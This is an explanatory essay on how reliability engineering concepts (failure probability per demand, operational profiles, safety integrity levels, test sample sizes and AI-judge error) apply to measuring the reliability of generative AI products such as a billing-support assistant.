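# Reliability Engineering for Generative AI Products: What a Product-Level Reliability Score Should Mean

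## What does reliability mean in engineering?

Reliability engineering studies how often systems fail and how well those failures can be predicted. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs a required service without failure, for a stated amount of use and under stated conditions. They applied this idea first to hardware and then to software, and some now apply it to generative models, the AI systems that write text or make images on request. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failing, when the tasks come from a given pattern of use.

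Customers, though, use a product rather than a bare model. The product includes the instructions the company gives the model, the filters around it, the documents and tools it can reach, and any staff who check its work. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support assistant for billing questions. The assistant reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents. It answers questions about the bill and can recommend passing the case to a person, but it cannot change the account.

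### Failures, faults and demands

A *failure* is an event in which the assistant does not deliver the service it is supposed to provide to the customer. A *fault* is a persistent defect that can cause failures, such as a policy document that still gives last year's late fee, or an instruction that leads the model to ignore mid-month plan changes. A fault causes a failure only when a customer asks a question that triggers it, and some faults are never triggered.

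A *demand* is one occasion on which someone asks the product to do its job. What counts as one demand is a choice. For the billing assistant, Zhao chooses the whole conversation, which starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is transferred to a human agent, gives up or reaches the turn limit. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as 10,000 conversations or a month of service. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of demands and conditions in actual use, including how often customers ask each question.

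Engineers also need a procedure for deciding whether a given conversation failed, which they call the *oracle*. It may be a rule that checks whether the amount in the answer matches the amount in the account, a human rater, or another AI model acting as judge. In *Software Reliability Theory*, a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. That definition works for a program that crashes but works badly for a billing assistant, because a customer who gets a confident wrong answer about a late fee may not notice the error. Zhao instead defines failure by the requirements, and treats the judgement as a separate measurement that can miss real failures or flag acceptable answers.

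Failures also differ in *severity*, or how bad their consequences are. Engineers usually sort them into classes such as minor, major and catastrophic, which they define differently for each system. In Zhao's scheme for the assistant, failures in class 3 or higher include giving materially wrong billing guidance, disclosing private account details, and telling a customer that a dispute is resolved when it isn't, while an awkward phrase would be well below class 3.

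### From demands to a probability

Engineers express reliability as a probability even for conventional software, which is deterministic. If a program fails on some input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) points out that hardware fails largely because parts break at random, while software fails because of mistakes in its design, but the person relying on the system faces uncertainty in both cases. Software failures are unpredictable because nobody knows which inputs will come next or where the remaining faults are.

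The operational profile and the oracle together give the basic quantity, the *probability of failure on demand*. Write P(x) for the frequency of demand x in actual use, and F(x) for the verdict on it, 1 if the product fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

p = Σ P(x) × F(x),

where the sum runs over all possible demands. In words: add up the frequencies of the demands on which the product fails. Here is a toy version for the billing assistant, with invented numbers and only four possible questions.

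| Question | Answer | Share among households | Share among small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is my bill due? | right | 60% | 40% |
| Why is this bill higher than the last one? | right | 25% | 25% |
| Did you charge me twice? | right | 12% | 15% |
| What do I owe after changing plan mid-month? | wrong | 3% | 20% |

For households p is 0.03, and for small firms it is 0.20. Both use the same software with the same single fault, but small firms encounter that fault nearly seven times as often. This is what Zhao means by calling reliability user-specific. A failure probability is incomplete without an operational profile.

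To get from one demand to many, multiply. If each demand is an independent draw from the same profile, the probability of getting through N of them without a failure is

R(N) = (1 − p)^N.

A household that asks ten questions has a 74% chance of ten right answers (0.97 to the tenth power), and a small firm has an 11% chance. This formula assumes that the answers are independent, so it doesn't apply to a firm that changes its plan once and then comes back nine times about the same bill. It also doesn't hold if the company alters the assistant halfway through, or if memory of earlier conversations affects later answers.

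(In functional safety, the field that deals with protective equipment, "probability of failure on demand" covers only dangerous failures. The sum has the same form whichever failures one chooses to count.)

### Failures per hour

A probability per demand suits a product that waits for requests. A flight-control system works continuously and has no natural demands to count, so engineers state a rate of failures per hour. If that rate is a constant λ, the chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and the *mean time between failures* is 1/λ. This mean is easy to misread, because a system with a mean time between failures of 3,000 hours has only about a 37% chance of running that long without a failure.

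Multiplying the probability of failure per demand by the number of demands per hour converts one measure to the other. If the billing assistant fails once in 1,000 conversations and holds 200 an hour, the company sees a failure every five hours on average. A customer who writes in twice a year can expect one every 500 years. Both figures are correct, but a company that quotes only one can badly mislead people.

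The same conversion matters when comparing requirements across industries. Littlewood and Strigini give 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour as the usual requirement for flight control in airliners, and 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for some nuclear protection systems, which act only when a reactor gets into a potentially dangerous state. If that happens once a year, 10⁻⁴ failures per demand is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The nuclear requirement is then about ten times looser than the airliner one, although the unconverted figures differ by a factor of 100,000.

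### Safety integrity levels

The international standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, turns these measures into classes. It sorts safety functions (a valve that opens when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high, for example) into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs, each with a target range for dangerous failures. According to the British regulator HSE, a function that has to act no more than once a year counts as low-demand, and its target is a probability per demand. A function that acts more often than that, or all the time, gets a target per hour. The text of the standard from IEC (1997), the International Electrotechnical Commission, has these bands:

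| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper limit. Lundteigen and Rausand give the same figures in *Concepts and Requirements*, the slides to a university textbook. They describe a SIL 2 function as one that fails less than once in 100 demands or, in high-demand mode, less than once in 100 years, rounding a year to 10,000 hours.

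Even official sources sometimes misstate the SIL bands. HSE's guidance gives 10⁻⁶ as the lowest probability of failure on demand that anyone may claim, but the standard gives 10⁻⁵. A slide in an overview by IEC (2022) places a risk reduction factor of 80 in SIL 2. That factor is the inverse of the failure probability, so 80 means a probability of 1/80, or 0.0125, which is in SIL 1 according to the table on the same slide.

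A safety integrity level (SIL) is a target for a single safety function, so it makes no sense to give one to a whole product. The IEC accepted in the 1997 text that engineers could check the numbers by calculation only for hardware. For design faults, which include every software fault, they have to rely on qualitative methods and judgement. Software's SIL therefore rests largely on how people specified, built and checked it, and is not a measured failure rate.

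*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, compares these bands with model accuracy. It says that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, which is less than the levels require. That is surely right, but the comparison needs a conversion, because accuracy is measured per prediction and the paper's SIL table is per hour. If a model is 99% accurate, makes one prediction an hour, and every error is dangerous, it produces 10⁻² dangerous failures an hour, a thousand times the upper limit of SIL 1. The rate would be higher with more predictions per hour and lower if most errors were harmless.

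### Why counting faults doesn't work

Counting bugs is much easier than estimating reliability, but a bug count is a poor substitute because many bugs almost never cause a failure. The classic evidence is Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. Zhao reports that about a third of the faults in it were so hard to trigger that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, puts the share of these "5,000-year" bugs at more than 60%, perhaps because he includes the next-rarest class, but either figure supports the conclusion.

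Zhao calculates that removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers a product's failure rate by 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive maintenance comes from removing a fairly small number of high-rate faults, which tend to show up early in the software's life.

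Reliability can also improve while the number of faults grows. Littlewood estimates that the time between Windows failures rose from about 300 hours in the 95 and 98 versions to about 3,000 hours later, even though Windows had grown larger and more complex and so presumably had more faults. At a typical commercial rate of 30 faults per thousand lines, Windows XP would have contained more than a million faults.

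Adams's data are old, and Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny. But Jones also counts it among the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged by machine usage. Most fault data include no measure of use, so the fault counts can't be turned into rates.

### Accuracy, safety, security and risk

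Accuracy is the proportion of right answers on a fixed set of test questions. Reliability is a prediction about future demands, and the two agree only if the test questions resemble those demands. In an example that Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Someone whose work resembles the first test nine times in ten, and the second test otherwise, could expect about 87% right answers. With those proportions reversed, the figure is about 59%.

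Safety concerns harm, and IEC defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a product can have either safety or reliability without the other. A billing assistant that fails once in 100,000 conversations is very reliable, but it may well be unsafe if that failure gives a customer's address and account history to a stranger. Another assistant might give up on most disputes and send the customer to a human agent. If its job is to resolve disputes, it is very unreliable, but the only harm to customers is the time they spend waiting.

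A product can also be reliable but unsafe if it perfectly meets a bad specification. If the specification doesn't require the assistant to verify who is asking, reading out an account to the wrong person violates no requirement, and an oracle that checks only the requirements will pass it. Bad specifications also cause incidents in physical plants. IEC's overview summarizes a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, where the specification was the primary cause in 44% of cases.

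Security has to account for attackers, while reliability estimates assume that demands arrive at their ordinary frequencies. An attacker has no reason to keep to those frequencies. In the toy table above, an attacker among the households would ask about mid-month plan changes every time and see a failure rate of 100%, while other households see 3%.

*Risk* combines frequency with harm. Stating a risk means listing the scenarios in which something goes wrong, each with its likelihood and consequence. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) describes the common way to condense such a list, which is to multiply each frequency by its severity and add up the products. Suppose the assistant gives 2,000 clumsy answers a year, each costing the company $5 in repeat calls, and leaks an account once in ten years at a cost of $100,000. Each scenario costs an average of $10,000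 a year, so they contribute equally to the sum, though few people would consider them the same problem. The paper also allows a stricter comparison, in which each class of consequence has its own tolerable frequency, so a company can accept the frequency of the clumsy answers but not that of the leak.

### What changes with a generative product

Zhao's position is that generative products need harder modelling but no new meaning of reliability. That seems right, though "harder" covers a lot.

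A real billing assistant can face anything a customer types, in any language and after any history, so whoever writes the operational profile has to group demands into kinds. Wording can still change the outcome within a kind. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is an extreme across formats, not a failure rate in use, because it doesn't show how often real users hit the bad formats. It does show that one test question per kind is not enough.

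A generative model may also answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so the verdict F(x) can no longer be just 0 or 1. It is replaced by q(x), the probability that the product fails on demand x, and the sum becomes p = Σ P(x) × q(x). If the assistant gets mid-month plan changes wrong 30% of the time, that question adds 0.009 to the households' total instead of 0.03. A tester who tries the question once has a 70% chance of seeing it pass.

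It can also be unclear what counts as wrong. A late fee has a correct amount, but reasonable people disagree about whether a reply was too curt, or whether declining to answer is a failure or a sensible precaution. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues that compared several families of language models. The versions that developers had adapted to follow instructions were correct more often. They also avoided fewer questions and produced more plausible wrong answers, and the human participants overlooked some of the errors. When people serve as the oracle, they can therefore miss more failures even as the product appears to improve.

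The product also keeps changing. Its *configuration* is the exact version of everything that shapes its behavior, including the model's weights, the company's instructions, the filters and the routing of requests. A company may change any of these in an ordinary week. Chen and colleagues found substantial differences in behavior between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A failure probability estimated in the spring may therefore describe a product that customers can no longer use by the autumn.

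## What must be stated before a reliability number means anything?

Suppose the company behind the billing assistant advertises it as 98% reliable. A small firm can't do much with that figure without knowing whose questions the company counted, what it treated as a failure, and which version it tested. Zhao argues that because reliability depends on the user, an assessment should produce a claim about a product for a specified group of users. The claim should have an expiry date, and it should not be reused as a general score for the model in other deployments.

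Zhao's example is a rule for accepting or rejecting the billing assistant. The company accepts this version of the service only if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of dispute conversations end in a serious failure (class 3 or higher), given the mix of billing disputes its customers actually bring. The decision holds for a limited period, and only while changes to the service stay within set limits. The 2.5% is hypothetical, and Zhao doesn't recommend it for real deployments.

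The rule depends on an *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at the stated confidence. Zhao imagines a test that gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. Twelve serious failures in 667 independent conversations would produce roughly those figures. The estimate is below the required 2.5% but the bound is above it, so the company should not accept this version. The test hasn't shown that the true rate is above 2.5% either, and testing more conversations could show whether it is.

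In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) ask for much the same things as Zhao under three headings: a definition of failure, evidence, and an "operational envelope" of users, inputs, tools and conditions. Zhao's longer list is more useful in practice because leaving out any one item can change the reliability number a great deal, even when the model stays the same.

### The users and their tasks

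The task mix alone can change a reliability score substantially. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept these results fixed and changed only the assumed mix of the two kinds of question. The table gives the chance of getting one task right and of getting ten in a row right.

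| Mix (BoolQ / RACE-H) | GPT-4o, one task | GPT-4o, ten tasks | Sonnet 4.5, one task | Sonnet 4.5, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 10% / 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

With GPT-4o, someone in the top row completes ten tasks without an error about one time in four, and someone in the bottom row about one time in 200. The multiplication assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, as in the researchers' tests.

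Both models are old now, and the mixes are illustrative because nobody measured how real users divide their questions between these two kinds. GPT-4o's 55.2% is also oddly low, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82% on the same questions. The low score may be due as much to how the researchers requested or marked the answers as to GPT-4o's reading. The arithmetic works the same way whatever the explanation.

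An overall benchmark score also has a task mix. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, they weighted each test by its number of questions, which gave a mix of 48% and 52%. Those weights reflect how many questions the test authors happened to write. Benchmark authors also tend to choose hard questions to expose weaknesses. Zhao compares this to a driving instructor who makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres. Predicting how the learner will drive next week requires a route closer to ordinary driving.

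People also differ in how they behave while asking. *AgentWorld* (2026) ran a production customer-support agent through five tasks with four simulated customers: one impatient, one analytical, one aggressive and one anxious. Testers who used only the analytical customer would have reported that the agent passed every time. Nineteen conversations are too few to estimate a failure rate for any of these groups, but the experiment shows how a tester who writes calm, orderly prompts could miss failures that other customers would meet.

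### One demand and one failure

In the same experiment, 14 of the 19 conversations stopped at a step limit and five ended naturally. The result depends heavily on whether those 14 count as failures, as successes or not at all. Zhao therefore wants the scoring rules to cover every way a conversation can end, including the customer giving up. The result also depends on whether the score counts messages or conversations. If 1% of the assistant's messages contain an error, and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of conversations with ten assistant messages contain at least one.

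Handing a customer to a human agent is harder to classify as a success or a failure. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when the system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case on. Zhao leaves the choice to whoever writes the reliability claim. That seems better for a billing assistant, because under Pan and colleagues' rule a product that transfers every dispute would have a perfect record. Pan and colleagues are stricter about correct answers, which they count as reasoning failures if the model reached them through invalid reasoning.

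How serious an error must be to count can change the figure just as much. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, before the US midterm elections. The test produced four possible error rates. In the October data, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across questions of every kind, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim.

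### The same request in different words

A customer who thinks a charge is a duplicate can express that in countless ways. Zhao represents this variation with a further distribution inside each kind of demand. Write K(x | d) for how often this group of users puts demand d in the form x, and q(x) for the probability that the product fails on that form. Then

p = Σ P(d) × [Σ K(x | d) × q(x)],

where the inner sum is the failure probability for one kind of demand, averaged over the ways people actually express it. A company that tests with a random sample of real customer messages doesn't need to estimate K separately, because the sample already contains the different wordings in the right proportions. Adding a correction for wording would count the same variation twice.

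The 76-point figure from Sclar and colleagues dates from 2023, and more recent measurements of the effect are smaller but not negligible. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording and formatting of six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The most damaging change to individual words, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The most damaging paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look worse than it would at full effort.

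Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in each model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to their wording. If a model gets a question right under a fraction s of the wordings, the question adds s(1 − s) to the wording part. That amount is zero when the model always gets the question right or always wrong, and largest when it gets the question right under half the wordings. Wording accounted for more than a quarter of the total variation in the two commercial models and about half in most of the open ones. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from the model's own randomness. A large share also doesn't mean that a model fails often, because a model that is nearly always right has little total variation to divide.

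In *Flaw or Artifact*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) challenge this kind of evidence, arguing that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They gave Google's Gemma-2 a science test with 12 different sets of instructions. Under the usual automatic scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another AI model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point, because many of the answers previously marked wrong were correct but in an unexpected form.

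That result is convincing about averages, but a user sees the answer to one particular wording. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to a sample of questions from six tests. The verdict was the same under all 12 wordings for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on a graduate-level science test. They present these figures as evidence of stability. But for the remaining 27% of the full sample, whether the answer was marked right depended on the wording, and an average can hide this because the gains and losses can cancel out.

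Marking can't explain the results in *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) either. The study tested AI agents that handle email, and one of its benchmarks, WorkBench, checks only whether the agent leaves the mailbox and other data in the correct state. Using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, the agent completed 90.7% of the original requests. Success fell by 10.7 points when the requests were indirect (for example, "I'm not sure Dana ever got the agenda" instead of "send Dana the agenda") and by 12.2 points when they were formally worded. On ToolTalk, a harder benchmark where the agent started at 52.7%, success fell by 22.4 points with indirect requests and by 14.7 points with requests in Indian English. The agents mostly left out actions they should have taken, rather than taking more wrong ones.

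An AI model wrote the indirect and formal versions and a set of grammatical rules produced the dialects, so these are stress tests, not samples of how people write. Still, they show how K affects a failure rate. On WorkBench, the agent failed on about 9% of plain requests and 20% of indirect ones. Its overall failure rate would be about 10% for a group that made one request in ten indirectly, and nearly 15% for a group that made half of them indirectly. The same agent would therefore be less reliable for people who tend to ask indirectly than for people who ask plainly.

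### Who decides what failed

An AI judge is itself sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, using two versions of the same instructions. Over ten questions with 20 trials each, the new wording changed GPT-4o-mini's usual choice on two questions and GPT-4.1-mini's on three, though ten questions is a very small sample. Hua and colleagues found almost no difference when they switched judges, and Gemma-2 averaged 90.27% under both.

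These findings are probably compatible, because the judges in the study by Hua and colleagues only had to check whether an answer matched the correct one they were given, while the others had to decide which answer was better. A company can expect consistent verdicts on whether the assistant quoted the right late fee, but much less consistent ones on whether it was helpful.

When failures are rare, even a good judge can distort the measured rate. Suppose 1.8% of conversations end in a serious failure. A judge that misses a quarter of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will report a rate of 2.3%, and more than 40% of the failures it reports will be false alarms. Zhao proposes having experts check a sample of conversations and carrying the judge's estimated errors into the final bound. He also wants the judge to have its own version number, separate from the product's, because a new judge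 can change the measured rate even if the service hasn't changed.

### Which product, and for how long

The voting test led to a dispute about what the testers had measured. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. A spokesperson for Anthropic told NPR that the testers had done part of the work through the company's developer interface, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's answers through that interface with its answers on the web and found similar results.

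Neither statement settles whether the figure of one in three applies to the chatbot that voters use or only to a configuration that mainly developers use. Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been missing, which leaves open whether they would have corrected a registration deadline. The testers' comparison was an internal study, so outsiders have to take "comparable" on trust. Asking both versions the same questions on the same days, with the same scoring, would settle it. Copilot's figure may also be out of date, since Microsoft said it had already improved the chatbot's election answers.

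Meta made a stronger version of Anthropic's argument in early 2024, after a similar test found that five models gave inaccurate election information more than half the time. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta pointed out that the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers. Meta said it had given the same prompts to Meta AI, its consumer product, and that most of the answers sent people to state election authorities. Both sides could be right, since they were describing different products. The test could be evidence about an app built on Llama 2 without added safeguards, but it would be very little evidence about Meta AI.

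An agent's reliability can depend on the appearance and content of the software it operates. *OpenApps* (2025) varied both while testing agents on simple tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75% across versions of the app. Repeated tests in one version would have missed most of that range.

Pan and colleagues hold that evidence covers only the exact configuration tested. When a company changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow, it should document the change and retest whatever the change affects. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it, yet no single component seems to have failed. Testing the model alone would not find that problem, nor would a test run before the outdated document entered the collection.

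Fully retesting a product after each change would be impractical if it changes every week. Zhao suggests light monitoring most of the time, with a full round of acceptance tests after material changes. A reliability claim also needs a review date, because the users can change even when the product doesn't. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use. If a chatbot failed on 5% of those requests and 1% of all others, that shift alone would raise its overall failure rate from 1.6% to 2.0%.

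### Can a company with a billion users state a profile?

The obvious objection to Zhao is that a general chatbot, unlike a billing assistant, has no narrow job or customer list. Its users include schoolchildren, lawyers and people asking about a rash, and no single distribution describes them.

OpenAI and its academic partners analysed 1.5 million conversations when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of those conversations. Computer programming was a fairly small share, so a reliability figure from coding tests would cover little of what these users do.

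This is a start on an operational profile, but the categories are much too broad. "Seeking information" could cover both a question about a film and one about a voter registration deadline, and a chatbot may well answer the second far less reliably. The shares also don't show which answers were wrong. A vendor could divide its own records more finely, as far as privacy allows, but outsiders can't.

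It helps to split users into segments and state a separate reliability claim for each. Chatterji and colleagues found that use for work was more common among educated people in well-paid professions, and that writing dominated work tasks. A vendor could therefore make one claim for office writing and another for homework help, each with its own definition of failure. Small segments will have few observations, so Zhao suggests statistical methods that use some information from similar groups. A segment's average can still meet a limit when some of its users see far more failures than others. If 90% of users see a failure rate of 0.5% and the rest see 20%, the average is 2.45%, just inside the limit in Zhao's example.

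A vendor that can't estimate the mix can state a range of plausible mixes and report the failure rate at both ends. If between 10% and 90% of a user's reading questions resemble BoolQ, GPT-4o's failure rate is between 13% and 41%, and Sonnet 4.5's is between 11% and 15%. The uncertainty about the mix is the same for both models, but Sonnet's failure range is narrower because its scores on the two kinds of task are closer together. With two kinds of task, the width of the failure range is the difference between the two failure rates multiplied by the width of the range of mixes.

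So the objection is strongest for products whose performance varies by task. A vendor whose chatbot performs about equally well on every kind of task hardly needs to know who its users are, but it has to test widely enough to show that performance is even. If performance varies, the vendor can report a wide range, publish separate figures for each segment, or quote the rate for the worst kind of task. It can't honestly present one number as the rate for everyone, and Zhao's argument implies that it shouldn't.

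None of these methods helps with demands that nobody has tested, because no choice of weights can make up for missing observations. Zhao accepts that the right output may then be a cautious bound or a statement that the evidence doesn't support the claim. He also says that nobody has yet validated his framework as a whole. In particular, researchers still have to show that profiles built from past use predict the failures users later encounter.

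## How much testing does a failure-rate claim need?

The billing assistant's rule requires 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of dispute conversations end in a serious failure. The cheapest way to meet it is to run a batch of test conversations and see no serious failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. The company needs n to be large enough that a product right at the limit would get through at most 5% of the time:

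(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.025 this gives 118.3, so the company needs 119 conversations. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, a good shortcut is n ≈ 3/p. If some conversations fail, the company can still make the claim, but it needs a larger batch:

| Claim: failure rate below | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
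| 2.5% | 119 | 188 | 250 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 | about 630,000 |

The 95% means that a product with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular product is below the limit.

Good products can easily fail the smallest test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 30% chance of completing 119 conversations without a failure. If the company plans 250 conversations and allows two failures, the same assistant passes 54% of the time. The company has to choose the plan in advance, though. If it starts with 119 conversations, extends to 188 after a failure and then to 250, a product that fails exactly 2.5% of the time has about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three stages. Zhao similarly argues that monitoring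 needs rules that allow for repeated decisions.

At 200 conversations an hour, the assistant handles 3,000 in 15 hours and 300,000 in about two months. But if the company changes the assistant every week, each configuration gets only 33,600 conversations. Even if somebody checked all of them and found no failures, the result would support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 11,000.

### Very low rates

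By the same arithmetic, the failure rates that aviation requires would take too long to demonstrate by testing. For 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, 3/p is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of running one copy without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered running several separately written programs in parallel. That gives a very low combined rate only if the programs fail independently, and experiments can't establish independence at such rates. A company faces the same problem if it multiplies a model's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 by a filter's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and advertises one in a million. The requests that make the model fail may well make the filter fail too.

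Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. This method starts from a *prior* (a probability distribution for the failure rate before testing) and updates it with the test results. If all failure rates are equally likely under the prior, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%.

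*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much testing self-driving cars would need. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

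Assessors rarely start from nothing. They may know how earlier versions performed, how engineers built the product and what safeguards surround it. A Bayesian analysis can count this as evidence, but the result then depends on the prior, and few assessors can defend a complete probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues helped to develop in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), requires only one or two beliefs that assessors can defend. The analysis then uses the least favorable prior consistent with those beliefs.

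Suppose the assessors are 90% sure, before testing, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. They want to be 95% sure that it is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The least favorable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable product is hardest to detect. After n clean tests, their confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n).

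This reaches 95% confidence after 830 tests instead of about 3,000. If the assessors are only 50% sure at the start, treating their prior belief conservatively means they need about 3,270 tests, more than the simple formula requires.

The 90% is hard to justify for a generative product. Assessors can sometimes argue that a simple program may contain no relevant faults at all, which makes a long clean record much more persuasive. That argument is hard to make for a language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they took only the model's single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

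### Tests that fail together

Suppose the company scores 2,000 responses from 200 conversations, ten from each. Responses in one conversation share a customer, a bill and any earlier mistake, so they tend to fail together. If m is the number of responses per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two responses in the same conversation, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

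With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 3.7, so the 2,000 responses carry about as much information as 540 independent ones. If none of them failed, the upper confidence bound is about 0.55%, not the 0.15% the company would get by treating all 2,000 responses as independent. Longer conversations hardly help, because with 200 conversations and the same correlation, the effective sample size stays below about 670 however many responses each conversation contains.

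Counting each conversation as one demand removes this problem, but separate conversations can also fail together. Zhao points out that they may occur during the same incident, use the same version of the retrieved documents or run under the same serving conditions. If the policy document has the wrong late fee on the day of the test, every conversation about late fees may fail.

The correlation is also hard to measure when failures are rare, and impossible when there are none. The company would have to assume a value, perhaps based on the clustering of more common, less serious failures.

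### Judges that make mistakes

Suppose an AI judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good outputs. The failure rate it reports is

r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

With a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs reports 1.1%. That is eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. Rearranging the equation gives the correction:

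p = (r − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (0.01094 − 0.01) / 0.94 gives back 0.001. But this works only if the company knows f very precisely. If it believes f is 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.2%, and if it believes f is 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. To measure f to within a tenth of a percentage point, experts would need to check about 38,000 good outputs. It would be much less work for them to judge 3,000 test conversations themselves, which is enough to support a claim of 0.1% if none fail.

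A better plan is to have experts recheck only what the judge flags. In 100,000 conversations with 100 real failures, this judge flags 95 of the failures and 999 good outputs. The experts review these 1,094 conversations and, if they make no mistakes, confirm the 95 failures. They still have to allow for the failures the judge missed, but the result is much less sensitive to that error. If the judge might catch between 80% and 99% of failures, the estimated total is between 96 and 119.

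To estimate the share of failures the judge misses, the company needs a sample of failures found without the judge's help. A second AI judge may not be enough because, as Zhao notes, agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share. Zhao leaves open when error rates measured for one language or group of users apply to another.

### Error bars, pooling and priors

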